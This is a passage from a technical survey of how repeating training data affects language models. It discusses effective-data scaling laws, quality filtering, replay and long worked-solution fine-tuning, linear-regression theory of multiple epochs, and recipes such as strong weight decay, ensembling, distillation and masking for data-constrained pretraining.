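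To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues applied the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to the target text alone:

D′ = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))].

The first term counts the general tokens, which never lose value. In the second, τ is the value of a new target token relative to a general one, and R* again determines how quickly repeated tokens lose value. The loss on target text is then

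L = E + A/D′^α + γh,

where the last term is a penalty for relying heavily on the target data.

The formula gives a simple rule for when to stop repeating. Raising h slightly replaces a general token with a repeated target token, whose value has fallen to τe^(−(R−1)/R*). Without the final penalty, the exchange is worthwhile until the two have equal value, at

R = 1 + R* ln τ.

For example, if R* is 15 and a new German token is worth three general ones, the best number of passes is about 17. The penalty term lowers this somewhat. If τ is 1, repeating data has no benefit under the formula. This was the case in the duplicate experiments, where the repeated documents came from the same collection as the fresh ones and could only displace better training data.

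The team fitted the law to the first half of each run and tested it on the second. On a measure that gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition, it explained 95% of the variation in German loss, against 78% for a law that treats repeated tokens as new. Predictions were much less accurate for a model larger than any in the fit, where the two laws explained 65% and 59%. When the team used the law to choose the mixture, the typical choice wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, against 88% for the law that ignores repetition. The form of the law also implies that loss keeps falling as training continues at a fixed share h, but in the actual runs loss eventually rose when the share was large and the dataset small.

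The best number of passes varies with the amount of scarce data and the size of the model, so the figure of 15 to 20 does not apply generally. Another experiment used a 101-million-parameter model, 30 billion training tokens and two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The best number of passes was about 30 with 120 million scarce tokens and below seven with 3 billion, though the team let scarce data make up at most 60% of training tokens, which limited the 3-billion-token case to six passes. Larger models did best with fewer passes, although they still reached a lower loss than smaller ones. The exact number matters little, since a wide range of repeat counts came within 10% of the best result in terms of compute.

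The mathematical web pages in the Olmo 3 mix appear about 4.5 times. Twenty copies of them would take up about 12% of the mix. Sedova and colleagues' results suggest that some additional copies could improve mathematical ability, but Olmo's largest model is 40 times the size of the largest they trained. They also chose repeat counts to suit the target domain alone, whereas a developer has to consider what other data the additional copies would displace.

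### How strictly to filter

A strict quality filter leaves better data but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it more. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter therefore depends on the training budget. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs.

One widely used filter keeps about a tenth of the pairs. In a run that processed 128 million pairs, and so used each filtered pair ten times, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5% over no filtering. Its advantage shrank as training continued, and after about 450 million pairs, when the model had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results. A second filter, with an adjustable threshold, showed the same pattern. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs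 worked best in the shortest runs and keeping 40% worked worst, but the order was reversed in the longest runs.

Goyal and colleagues describe this with a half-life. Error after n samples follows an^b + d, where b is negative and a steeper b means more useful data. They assume that each repetition weakens the exponent, so that after k earlier viewings it is

b × (1/2)^(k/H),

where H is the half-life in repetitions. A strictly filtered pool starts with a steeper b but goes through its half-lives faster, because the model returns to each sample sooner.

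The figure of 35 passes does not transfer to text. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons, and a larger pool may remain useful for more passes. But the general result does hold for language models. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and trained 101-million-parameter models on mixtures of a high-quality band and ordinary web text. Documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss for the first 5 billion training tokens. After that, the broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile was better. At 30 billion tokens, the broader band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which held only 26 million tokens. When the team made all the bands five times larger, the 95th-to-99th percentile band stayed ahead until about 14 billion tokens.

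Short test runs can lead a developer to choose a filter that is too strict, because they barely repeat the filtered text. Reflection avoided this problem by scaling down the dataset for its Beam test runs.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The standard approach uses only the new data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that mixing in general web text can help a model learn the new material.

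Researchers trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million unique tokens of code, mathematics or instruction-following examples. They first tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for ordinary fine-tuning. Too many epochs raised the loss on new text from the target domain, as in pretraining. They then replaced part of the final stage with fresh general text, a technique called replay, without changing the total length of training.

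The table shows the gain in data efficiency, meaning how many times more target data the method without replay would have needed to reach the same loss. The last two columns compare against a stronger method that runs pretraining and fine-tuning as one continuous process and lowers the learning rate sharply at the end.

| Target data | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | Replay in continuous training | Replay and earlier use of target data |
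|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

For mathematics and instructions, the best schedules moved some of the target data into the main part of pretraining, and replay then became less important. In the code experiments, replay stopped helping once three quarters of the code appeared early. This fits the results of Sedova and colleagues, in which a small dataset could be repeated many more times when it was mixed with plenty of other text.

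The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. Continuous training alone was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, but most developers who adapt an existing model cannot use it because they only have the finished model. For them, replay is an easy improvement. With an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Kotha and Liang used it to raise success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay lengthens training, doubling the number of fine-tuning steps if half of them use general text.

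Developers often train models to reason by fine-tuning them on worked solutions that run to thousands of tokens. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained each model for a fixed number of steps and varied the number of different solutions in its training data. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every row uses 51,200 steps with one example per step.

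| Epochs and examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 epochs, 12,800 examples | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 epochs, 6,400 examples | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 examples | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 epochs, 1,600 examples | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 epochs, 400 examples | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

On the individual tests, Olmo 3 did 12 to 26 percentage points better after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The team chose the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, which if anything favors the single epoch in this comparison. But 128 epochs is not a good general choice, because Olmo 3 gained almost nothing beyond 16 epochs and both Qwen models got worse beyond 8 or 16. Gains generally stopped around when a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, so developers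 can use this as a signal to stop.

The paper's title is also broader than its result. With the number of steps fixed, more examples means fewer epochs. When the team held the number of epochs at 16 and raised the number of examples from 400 to 1,600, using solutions written by Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5%. More distinct examples still helped, provided the model saw each one often enough. With solutions from a much weaker model, the same increase made almost no difference.

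### Why accuracy can improve as loss gets worse

As Kopiczko and colleagues added epochs, Olmo 3's loss on new worked solutions rose substantially, but its accuracy improved until it levelled off. In pretraining, such a rise in loss would be a reason to stop. The team's measurements point to several causes for accuracy improving as loss rose, but they leave the full explanation as an open problem.

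The clearest effect of more epochs was that models learned to finish their answers. After one epoch, they completed 24% of their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers count as wrong, which explains why Olmo 3 scored 11.5% on GPQA after one epoch on 51,200 examples, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A large part of the gain therefore probably comes from giving an answer at all rather than from better reasoning.

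Greater confidence can also raise a model's loss without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model's first choice for the next token is correct 80% of the time. At first it gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and when the choice is wrong, it gives the correct token 0.05. Its average loss is 0.78. After many epochs the first choices are the same, but the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001. The loss rises to 1.39, although the model's first choice is right just as often. The model also now picks its first choice more often, which may help in a solution thousands of tokens long, where one stray token can ruin the reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues found that their models did become more confident with more epochs.

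Loss measures how well a model predicts one particular solution, while the tests check only the final answer. A model that solves a problem in a different way can have a high loss and still get the right answer.

Finally, the two stages of training have different purposes. In pretraining, a model has to acquire knowledge from the text, and memorising repeated pages takes capacity away from that. A fine-tuned model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the examples may mainly teach it how to set out and finish a long solution. In a further experiment that supports this interpretation, Olmo 3 learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0% with wrong answers and 37.3% with correct ones on AIME 2024, and 33.3% and 34.2% on AIME 2025. Repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting of general knowledge, as measured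 by MMLU, than training for the same number of steps on a larger dataset.

This kind of repetition does little to relieve a shortage of pretraining text. The team used solutions of at most 10,000 tokens, so 400 of them contain no more than 4 million tokens. The repetition instead saves a developer the cost of producing and checking more solutions.

The result also does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its own successful attempts at a problem. Each time developers reuse a problem, the model writes a new attempt and trains on new tokens, so limits on repeating fixed text do not determine how often a problem can be reused. Kopiczko and colleagues tested their models straight after fine-tuning. A later stage of reinforcement learning might also teach a model to finish its answers, which would reduce the advantage of repetition.

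## Theory of training several times on the same data

How many times training data can usefully be repeated depends on the language model's size, the data and the training settings, and experiments can test only a few combinations. Theorists have therefore studied linear regression, a much simpler model for which they can calculate the effect of each further pass over the data. Their calculations explain why the first few repeats are nearly as good as fresh data, but they predict less reliably how the number of useful repeats changes with scale.

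### Unlearned signal and fitted noise

In linear regression, each example is a list of numbers, called features, with a label that equals a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the method that trains language models, estimates the weights by taking one example at a time and adjusting the estimates to reduce the error on that example. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment.

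Each update is a linear function of the current weights, so theorists can combine thousands of them and calculate the expected error on new examples exactly or almost exactly. The error has two main parts, signal that the model has not yet learned and noise that it has fitted by mistake. The unlearned signal shrinks with every update, and at first repeated examples reduce it almost as fast as new ones. Noise from many different examples largely averages out, but a repeated example adds the same noise each time.

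### The effective reuse rate

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, used this setting to calculate how much new data repetition can replace. In their notation, K is the number of passes and N is the number of training examples, not the number of parameters. They define the effective reuse rate as

E(K, N) = N′/N,

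where N′ is the smallest dataset on which a single pass does at least as well as K passes over N examples. Each run uses the best constant learning rate for its length. If E(4, N) is 4, four passes are as good as four times the data, and if it is 1, the last three passes achieved nothing. The ratio of effective data to unique tokens in the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues measures the same thing.

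Their first case has a fixed number of features, d, all strong enough in the data for the model to learn their weights (the "strongly convex" case). Let λ be the strength of the weakest feature, S the sum of all the strengths, σ² the variance of the noise and η the learning rate. For a small number of passes, the error above the unavoidable minimum is about

A e^(−2ληKN) + ησ²S/4,

where A depends on the starting point. The first term is unlearned signal and the second is noise from recent updates. A longer run allows a lower learning rate, which reduces the noise without leaving more signal unlearned. At the best learning rate, the error is about

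σ²S log(KN)/(8λKN),

with a natural logarithm. K and N appear only as the product KN, so K passes over N examples are as good as one pass over KN. After many passes, a further term, σ²d/(2N), dominates. It comes from the noise in the N labels themselves, and more passes cannot reduce it. Setting the single-pass error on N′ examples equal to this floor gives the plateau:

- E(K, N) ≈ K when K is much smaller than log N;
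- E(K, N) ≈ (S/(4λd)) log N when K is much larger than log N.

The proof assumes that K grows no faster than N^0.1. If the hidden constant is 1, K can exceed log N only when the dataset has more than about 10^15 examples. However, Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern at ordinary dataset sizes in simulations with 100 features.

### A worked case with common and rare features

Text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. To imitate this, Yan and colleagues also analysed data in which each example contains a single feature and the labels have no noise. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^−(a−b), and its squared magnitude is i^−b.

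Two limits then determine the error. The model can only learn features that occur in the dataset, which are roughly the first N^(1/(a−b)). It also needs enough updates, because an example with a small magnitude barely moves the weight. K passes are enough to learn roughly the first (KN)^(1/a) features. More passes raise the second limit but not the first, so they stop helping once the two limits are equal, at K ≈ N^(b/(a−b)). The effective reuse rate levels off at about the same value.

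The table works this out for a = 4.5 and b = 1, the values in one of the team's simulations, ignoring constant factors.

| | 1 million examples | 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Features learned in one pass | 22 | 100 |
| Features learned in four passes | 29 | 136 |
| Features present in the dataset | 52 | 370 |
| Passes needed to learn them all | 52 | 370 |

Four passes over a million examples teach the model as many features as one pass over 4 million. After about 52 passes it has learned nearly everything in the dataset, and only new examples can add more. (The last two rows match only because b is 1.) In the simulation, the plateau grew as N^0.279, close to the predicted N^(2/7), or about N^0.286.

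In a third case, feature magnitudes fall much more slowly and the plateau grows as a power of log N. Going from a million to a billion examples raises the plateau 1.5-fold in the strongly convex case and about 7-fold in the worked case. The theory so predicts that larger datasets tolerate more passes, but the size of the effect depends on the distribution of common and rare patterns, which is hard to determine for real text.

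### The language-model check

Yan and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the losses with a single pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. For each dataset they recorded the saturation point, which they defined as the epoch at which E/K first fell below 0.75. The results followed

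K ≈ 0.80 log N + 5.21,

with N in billions of tokens. With a natural logarithm, the saturation point rises from about four epochs to about six as the dataset grows tenfold.

The team objects to the formula behind a universal four-epoch rule. Muennighoff and colleagues use the same discount for every dataset size, which always puts the saturation point at about 11 epochs. The new measurements contradict both that number and its constancy. They are compatible with the earlier finding that four epochs do little harm, because the fitted line gives a saturation point of seven to eight epochs for the 14 to 44 billion unique tokens in the earlier experiments. Four epochs would be near the limit for 0.2 billion tokens and cautious for a large corpus.

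The check doesn't establish whether dataset size itself matters, because the model stayed the same size and larger datasets therefore also meant more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's rule for the half-value point, which depends only on tokens per parameter, gives a similar rise for these runs, from about three epochs to six and a half. When Chai and Xiong enlarged the model and the dataset together, the best number of epochs hardly changed. Using the line for frontier models would therefore be risky. Its estimate of about 13 epochs at 10 trillion tokens is for a model with only 0.3 billion parameters.

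### Learning-rate decay and the shape of the signal

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and this weakens the first theorem. Yan and colleagues point out that the log N in the strongly convex case comes from keeping the learning rate constant. With a suitable decay, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible error. The reuse rate then has a ceiling proportional to the ratio of the strongest feature to the weakest, however large the dataset. But in language models, the saturation point still rose with dataset size when the team added a final epoch of decay. The fitted slope was about three times as steep as without it, though that fit covers only four dataset sizes.

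A separate result suggests that the growth does not depend on a constant learning rate when features follow a power law. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, analysed a learning rate that halves at regular intervals. Suppose that feature strengths fall as i^−p and that each feature's contribution to the label falls as i^−q, with p greater than q. After L updates on N examples, a sufficiently large model has

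- unlearned signal of about L^(−(q−1)/p);
- fitted noise of about L^(1/p)/N.

The two are equal at L = N^(p/q), so repeating the data reduces the error at the same rate as fresh data for about N^(p/q − 1) passes. With p = 2 and q = 1.5, as in the team's simulations, that is 100 passes for a million examples and 1,000 for a billion. These bounds ignore constant factors, so they don't show whether a repeated example is worth 90% or 50% of a fresh one.

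The same analysis shows that, with the best choice of model size, repeated passes reach the same error as fresh data for the same compute, while the dataset can grow more slowly. For p = 2 and q = 1.5, a thousandfold increase in compute requires 32 times as much data with repeated passes, compared with 100 times with fresh data. This saving occurs only when the signal is spread over many weak features. If q is somewhat larger than p, most of the signal lies in the strong features, and a single well-tuned pass already achieves the best rate.

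### When more passes raise the error

In the theorem of Yan and colleagues, the benefit of repetition levels off but never reverses. Two later theories do produce a reversal.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also use examples with one feature each, but their model has room for only a limited number of features. Its error comes from features it has no room for, features it has not yet learned, and noise it has fitted. Each pass over the data reduces the error from unlearned features but increases the error from fitted noise, so there is a best time to stop. The team proved that this time comes later when the labels are less noisy. On a fixed dataset, it comes earlier as the model grows beyond a certain size, but it comes later if the model and the dataset grow in proportion.

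Their experiments repeated text from one subject up to seven times within a mixture of fresh web text, at more than 100 tokens per parameter. The best number of repeats was five to six for mathematics, four to five for code, and three to four for Wikipedia and medical text. It rose slightly with model size, as the theorem predicts. It also tended to be higher for subjects on which the models reached a lower minimum loss (a correlation of −0.94). Li and colleagues explain this by treating a low loss as a sign of low noise, but the explanation is tentative because there were only four subjects. Chai and Xiong found that code tolerated fewer passes than web text, even though code is usually easy to predict.

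Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, calculated what happens when a model is trained on the same batches in the same order in every epoch. Their model learns weights on a random set of features. When it has as many parameters as training examples, its expected test error eventually grows as the square root of training time, even if the labels contain no noise. This growth comes from the random choice of features, which differs from model to model.

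The tests on language models disagree about the effect of dataset size:

| Study | Unique data | Measure | Change as data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.2 to 2 billion tokens | Epoch at which E/K falls below 0.75 | Rose from about 4 to 6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million tokens | Epoch with the lowest loss | Fell from 14 to 9 |
| Li and colleagues | 2.5% to 10% of the mixture | Number of repeats with the lowest loss | Almost none |

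The best number of epochs probably falls in the second row because an epoch on a tiny dataset provides so little training. Yang and colleagues made only 76 updates per epoch on 10 million tokens and 763 on 100 million. Fourteen epochs on the smaller dataset were about 1,070 updates and nine on the larger were about 6,870, so the best number of updates rose more than sixfold. In the third row, the amount of unique text varied only fourfold, and it was mixed with fresh web text. It is therefore reasonable to expect that larger datasets can be repeated more when a model of fixed size trains on at least a few hundred million tokens, but this isn't a general law.

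### Why repeating a subset can do more harm

The theories above describe training that repeats the whole dataset. To explain the damage from repeating a small subset, Chudnovsky and colleagues used a regression model in which the labels depend on many features but the learner observes only m of them. The hidden features act like noise. The training set contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each, and the learner chooses the weights that best fit all the rows.

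Copies of an example share the same hidden features, so their errors add up instead of averaging out. Repeating an example r times gives it r times the weight in the fit but multiplies its contribution to the variance by r². Let C_u and C_d be the matrices that sum the products of observed features over the single and the repeated examples. The expected test error is then proportional to

1 + tr[(C_u + rC_d)^−1 (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)^−1].

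If every example appears r times, the factors of r cancel and repetition has no effect, so the harm in this model comes entirely from repeating some examples more than others.

Suppose that the learner observes 100 features and has 10,000 rows, of which 1,000 are repeats. A rough calculation from the formula gives these values for the second term, the extra error from fitting a limited sample:

| Repeated rows | Extra error |
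|---|---|
| 1,000 different examples, once each | 0.010 |
| 10 examples, 100 times each | 0.038 |
| 1 example, 1,000 times | 0.019 |
| Deleted | 0.011 |

A single repeated example can distort the model's weights in only one direction, however often it appears. If the same number of training rows is divided among ten examples, they can distort the weights in ten directions, and each is still repeated often enough to have a large effect. If the rows are divided among hundreds of examples, each is repeated too few times to do much damage.

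In the team's simulations, the size of the most harmful subset increased as the learner observed more features, just as larger language models were harmed most by larger subsets. The theoretical model does not predict how quickly that size should grow, and the team found the peak in harm through simulations rather than a proof.

### What linear models leave out

The theory of linear regression convincingly explains why early repeats are so valuable. After one pass, a model has extracted only part of the signal in its data, and further updates recover more of it whether or not the examples are new. But the features in these models are fixed in advance, while a language model learns its features during training. Language models also use a different loss function and more complex optimisers, such as Adam, and Lin and colleagues list both as open problems.

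The learning rate has effects that the main theorems do not cover. Li and colleagues found that language models tolerated the most repeats when the learning rate stayed constant, and fewer the earlier it began to fall. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a simplified model in which a wide range of learning rates works well on fresh examples but fails on repeated ones. A repeated example has already left its own trace in the weights, and at these learning rates each repeat makes the trace larger. A learning rate tuned on a single pass may therefore be too high for several passes.

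The spacing between repeats also matters. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes waiting to repeat text until the model has begun to forget it, because an earlier repeat adds little and encourages memorisation. The reuse-rate theorems assume complete, shuffled passes over the data, so they do not cover the large losses that Chai and Xiong measured when they repeated each block several times in a row.

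The theorems also do not predict the measured constants, such as a half-value point near five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter. Calculating that number would require knowing the strength of each feature and the amount of noise in real text, but a language model has no fixed list of features to measure. The theories predict only average error, so they do not explain the fine-tuning runs in which accuracy improved while loss on new solutions rose.

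## Training recipes that get more from fixed data

Most of the experiments so far used standard training settings, including little or no weight decay, so the limits they showed could come from the text itself or from the way developers train on it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) investigated this by fixing a small dataset and placing no limit on compute. Its best recipe needed about a fifth as much data as the standard one but used a very large amount of compute.

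### Where the standard recipe stops

The team limited every model to the same 200 million tokens of web text. Their standard recipe used the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Too many epochs or too many parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss at any size was 3.75. A developer using this recipe would conclude that the dataset did not allow a lower loss.

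### Much stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter at each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, a setting of 0.1 removes 0.01% per update and a setting of 3.2 removes 0.32%. A parameter therefore stays large only if training repeatedly reinforces it. Patterns found throughout the text are reinforced constantly, but details unique to one document are reinforced only once per epoch, so strong decay removes more of what a model has merely memorised.

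Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and number of epochs. The best settings were far from the usual ones:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell with every increase in model size, even at seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. This agrees with linear regression theory, in which a model with too many parameters can get worse as it grows unless its regularisation is optimal at every size.

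Lovelace and colleagues measured the same effect with their penalty law. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, with all other settings unchanged, cut P, the coefficient of the repetition penalty, by about 70%. If the law's other constants stay the same, the best number of epochs for a given model and dataset becomes about 2.3 times as high. The models they trained at both settings had at most 1 billion parameters. Strong decay adds no computation to an update, but the law predicts that it outperforms the standard setting only above a certain compute budget.

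### Judging a recipe by its limit

Researchers normally compare recipes at equal compute. If compute is unlimited, a more relevant measure is the loss that a recipe approaches as its models grow, called its asymptote. Kim and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to their four model sizes:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The second term disappears as N grows, so the estimated asymptote is 3.43. A curve with three constants will fit four points easily, but the estimate does not depend on a long extrapolation, because the formula already gives 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02.

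To express differences in loss as amounts of text, the team also found the standard recipe's best loss on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43. It already repeats its data the best number of times, so this gain is in addition to the benefit of ordinary repetition.

### Averaging independently trained models

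Another way to use more compute, besides training a larger model, is to train several models and average their predictions, which is called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with a different random starting point and data order. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

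One explanation, which the team takes from earlier theoretical work, is that text often contains several clues to the next word. A single model tends to rely on only some of them, and independently trained models happen to learn different ones. Consistent with this explanation, ensemble members worked best with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as was best for a model used alone. These settings make each member overfit more, but averaging cancels part of the error.

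With these settings, the loss asymptote for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models was 3.27. Letting the models grow in size as well lowered it to 3.17. The table compares the estimated limits with the largest models the team actually trained. The last two columns show how many times more data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data multiple at that limit | Data multiple of the largest models trained |
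|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 (one model, 1.4 billion parameters) |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 (five models, 1.4 billion each) |

The 5.17 figure is less certain than the others because the team extrapolated first to an unlimited number of models and then to models of unlimited size. The 3.75 figure requires neither extrapolation, so it is the better guide to what a developer could achieve.

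Even this gain takes about 1.3 × 10^20 training operations if each of the five models makes 16 passes over the data. That is roughly 11,000 times as many as a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. With fresh text, the same compute would support a compute-optimal run on 21 billion tokens, over 100 times as much text, so ensembling makes sense only for a developer who cannot get that text.

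The compute required also grows with the square of the dataset if the models grow in proportion. For the developer with 1.34 trillion tokens from the earlier examples, the same recipe would require training five models of 9.4 trillion parameters each, which would take about 6 × 10^27 operations. It is unknown whether the gain would be the same at that scale. Kim and colleagues tested four dataset sizes, the largest with 1.6 billion tokens, and the three recipes improved at nearly the same rate as data grew. This suggests that the advantage stays constant, but 1.34 trillion tokens is more than 800 times their largest dataset.

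### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Developers can avoid this through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a better "teacher". Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

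The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. Its loss was also below 3.43, the estimated limit for single models of any size trained directly on the data, so that limit came from the training recipe and not from the text or the capacity of a small model. The developer still has to train the ensemble, generate the text and train the student.

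Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size. A student trained on text from a single 300-million-parameter model clearly outperformed its teacher, with a loss close to 3.43. The team's preferred explanation is that the student starts from different random values, so it combines what it learns itself with what the teacher learned, much like a small ensemble. The real text had to stay in the training mixture, because models trained only on generated text can deteriorate.

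### Mathematics mid-training

The results so far come from small models trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues also tried their methods in mid-training, a stage in which developers continue to train an existing model on selected text. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, and limited themselves to 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a mathematical dataset. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

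| Mid-training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| Same tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| Same tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble did slightly better than a model trained on the full dataset of 73 billion tokens, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. This overstates the value of the new methods for scarce data. Smaller batches alone added 3.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the ensemble's 4.8, and they might well have improved the full-data run too. Repeating the data added only 1.3 points, and stronger weight decay did not help. The ensemble may also have used more training compute than the run it beat. If each of its eight models made three passes over the 4 billion tokens, together they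 processed 96 billion.

### The slow-run competition

NanoGPT Slowrun is an open competition on the same problem. Participants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited compute, and whoever reaches the lowest loss on new text wins. The name contrasts it with "speedruns", in which participants try to reach a given loss as quickly as possible.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used the competition's 1.8-billion-parameter model, which has 18 parameters per training token. Their baseline, an ensemble of eight models each trained for 32 epochs, was already about 10 times as data-efficient as the reference model by the competition's measure.

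Training every member of the ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so the team collected many models from each run. Every two epochs, they raised the learning rate sharply, then lowered it and saved a copy of the model. The high rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate lets it settle into a new one. After a few cycles, each new copy was also trained to match the predictions of the one before it, a form of distillation. The team then used a small set of additional text to set each copy's weight in the average.

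| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

The new method matched the baseline after only 56 epochs in total, so its main benefit is to reduce the compute needed for ensembling. The longest version trained for 960 epochs and used at least 10^21 operations, but nearly quadrupling the number of epochs lowered the loss by only 0.016. The method's best ensemble at 256 epochs contained 128 copies, all of which have to run for every prediction, although 16 copies did almost as well. The data-efficiency figures are not comparable with the 5.17 reported by Kim and colleagues, who measured against a standard recipe they had tuned for the best number of epochs.

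### Masking and re-tokenising repeated text

In computer vision, developers have long altered images each time they reuse them, for instance by cropping them differently. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried a similar approach for text. At each step, their model predicts every next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy in which a random share of the tokens is hidden. The training loss is

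L = L(normal text) + λL(masked text),

where λ sets how much the masked copy counts. Masking makes it harder to recognise a memorised passage from a rare name or an odd phrase, so the model has to rely more on patterns that also occur elsewhere.

The team trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, with strong weight decay in every run. Masking lowered the loss for every model size and in each of five repeats. The reduction grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Masking also helped on code, although the team had tuned the settings only for web text. Results on language tasks were more mixed. The largest model improved on six of eight measures, with its biggest gain, 10.2 percentage points, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

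Xu and colleagues estimate that, on their largest datasets (200 to 400 million tokens), masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Masking roughly doubles the compute per training step because the model processes each text twice. The gain is small compared with that from ensembles, but masking produces a single ordinary model that needs no extra compute to run.

A developer can also vary at random how the tokeniser splits words into tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a word the same way every time, but with random splitting, "training" is sometimes "train" and "ing" and sometimes three or four smaller pieces. The model then processes a different sequence of tokens each time a page is repeated. Chai and Xiong tested this on models of at most 2 billion parameters and found that it helped only under heavy repetition. It also produces more tokens from the same text,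 so each epoch takes more compute. At the two to four epochs that are common in practice, random splitting is probably not worth using.

### Why diffusion models tolerate more epochs

Masking is central to diffusion language models. Nearly all language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides. During training, the share of hidden tokens varies at random from almost none to all. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over a series of steps.

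Repeated text is less repetitive for a diffusion model than for an autoregressive one. In an autoregressive model, a passage of 1,000 tokens gives the same 1,000 prediction problems in every epoch. A diffusion model can hide any combination of those tokens, which gives 2^1,000 possible versions, so it is very unlikely to train on the same version twice.

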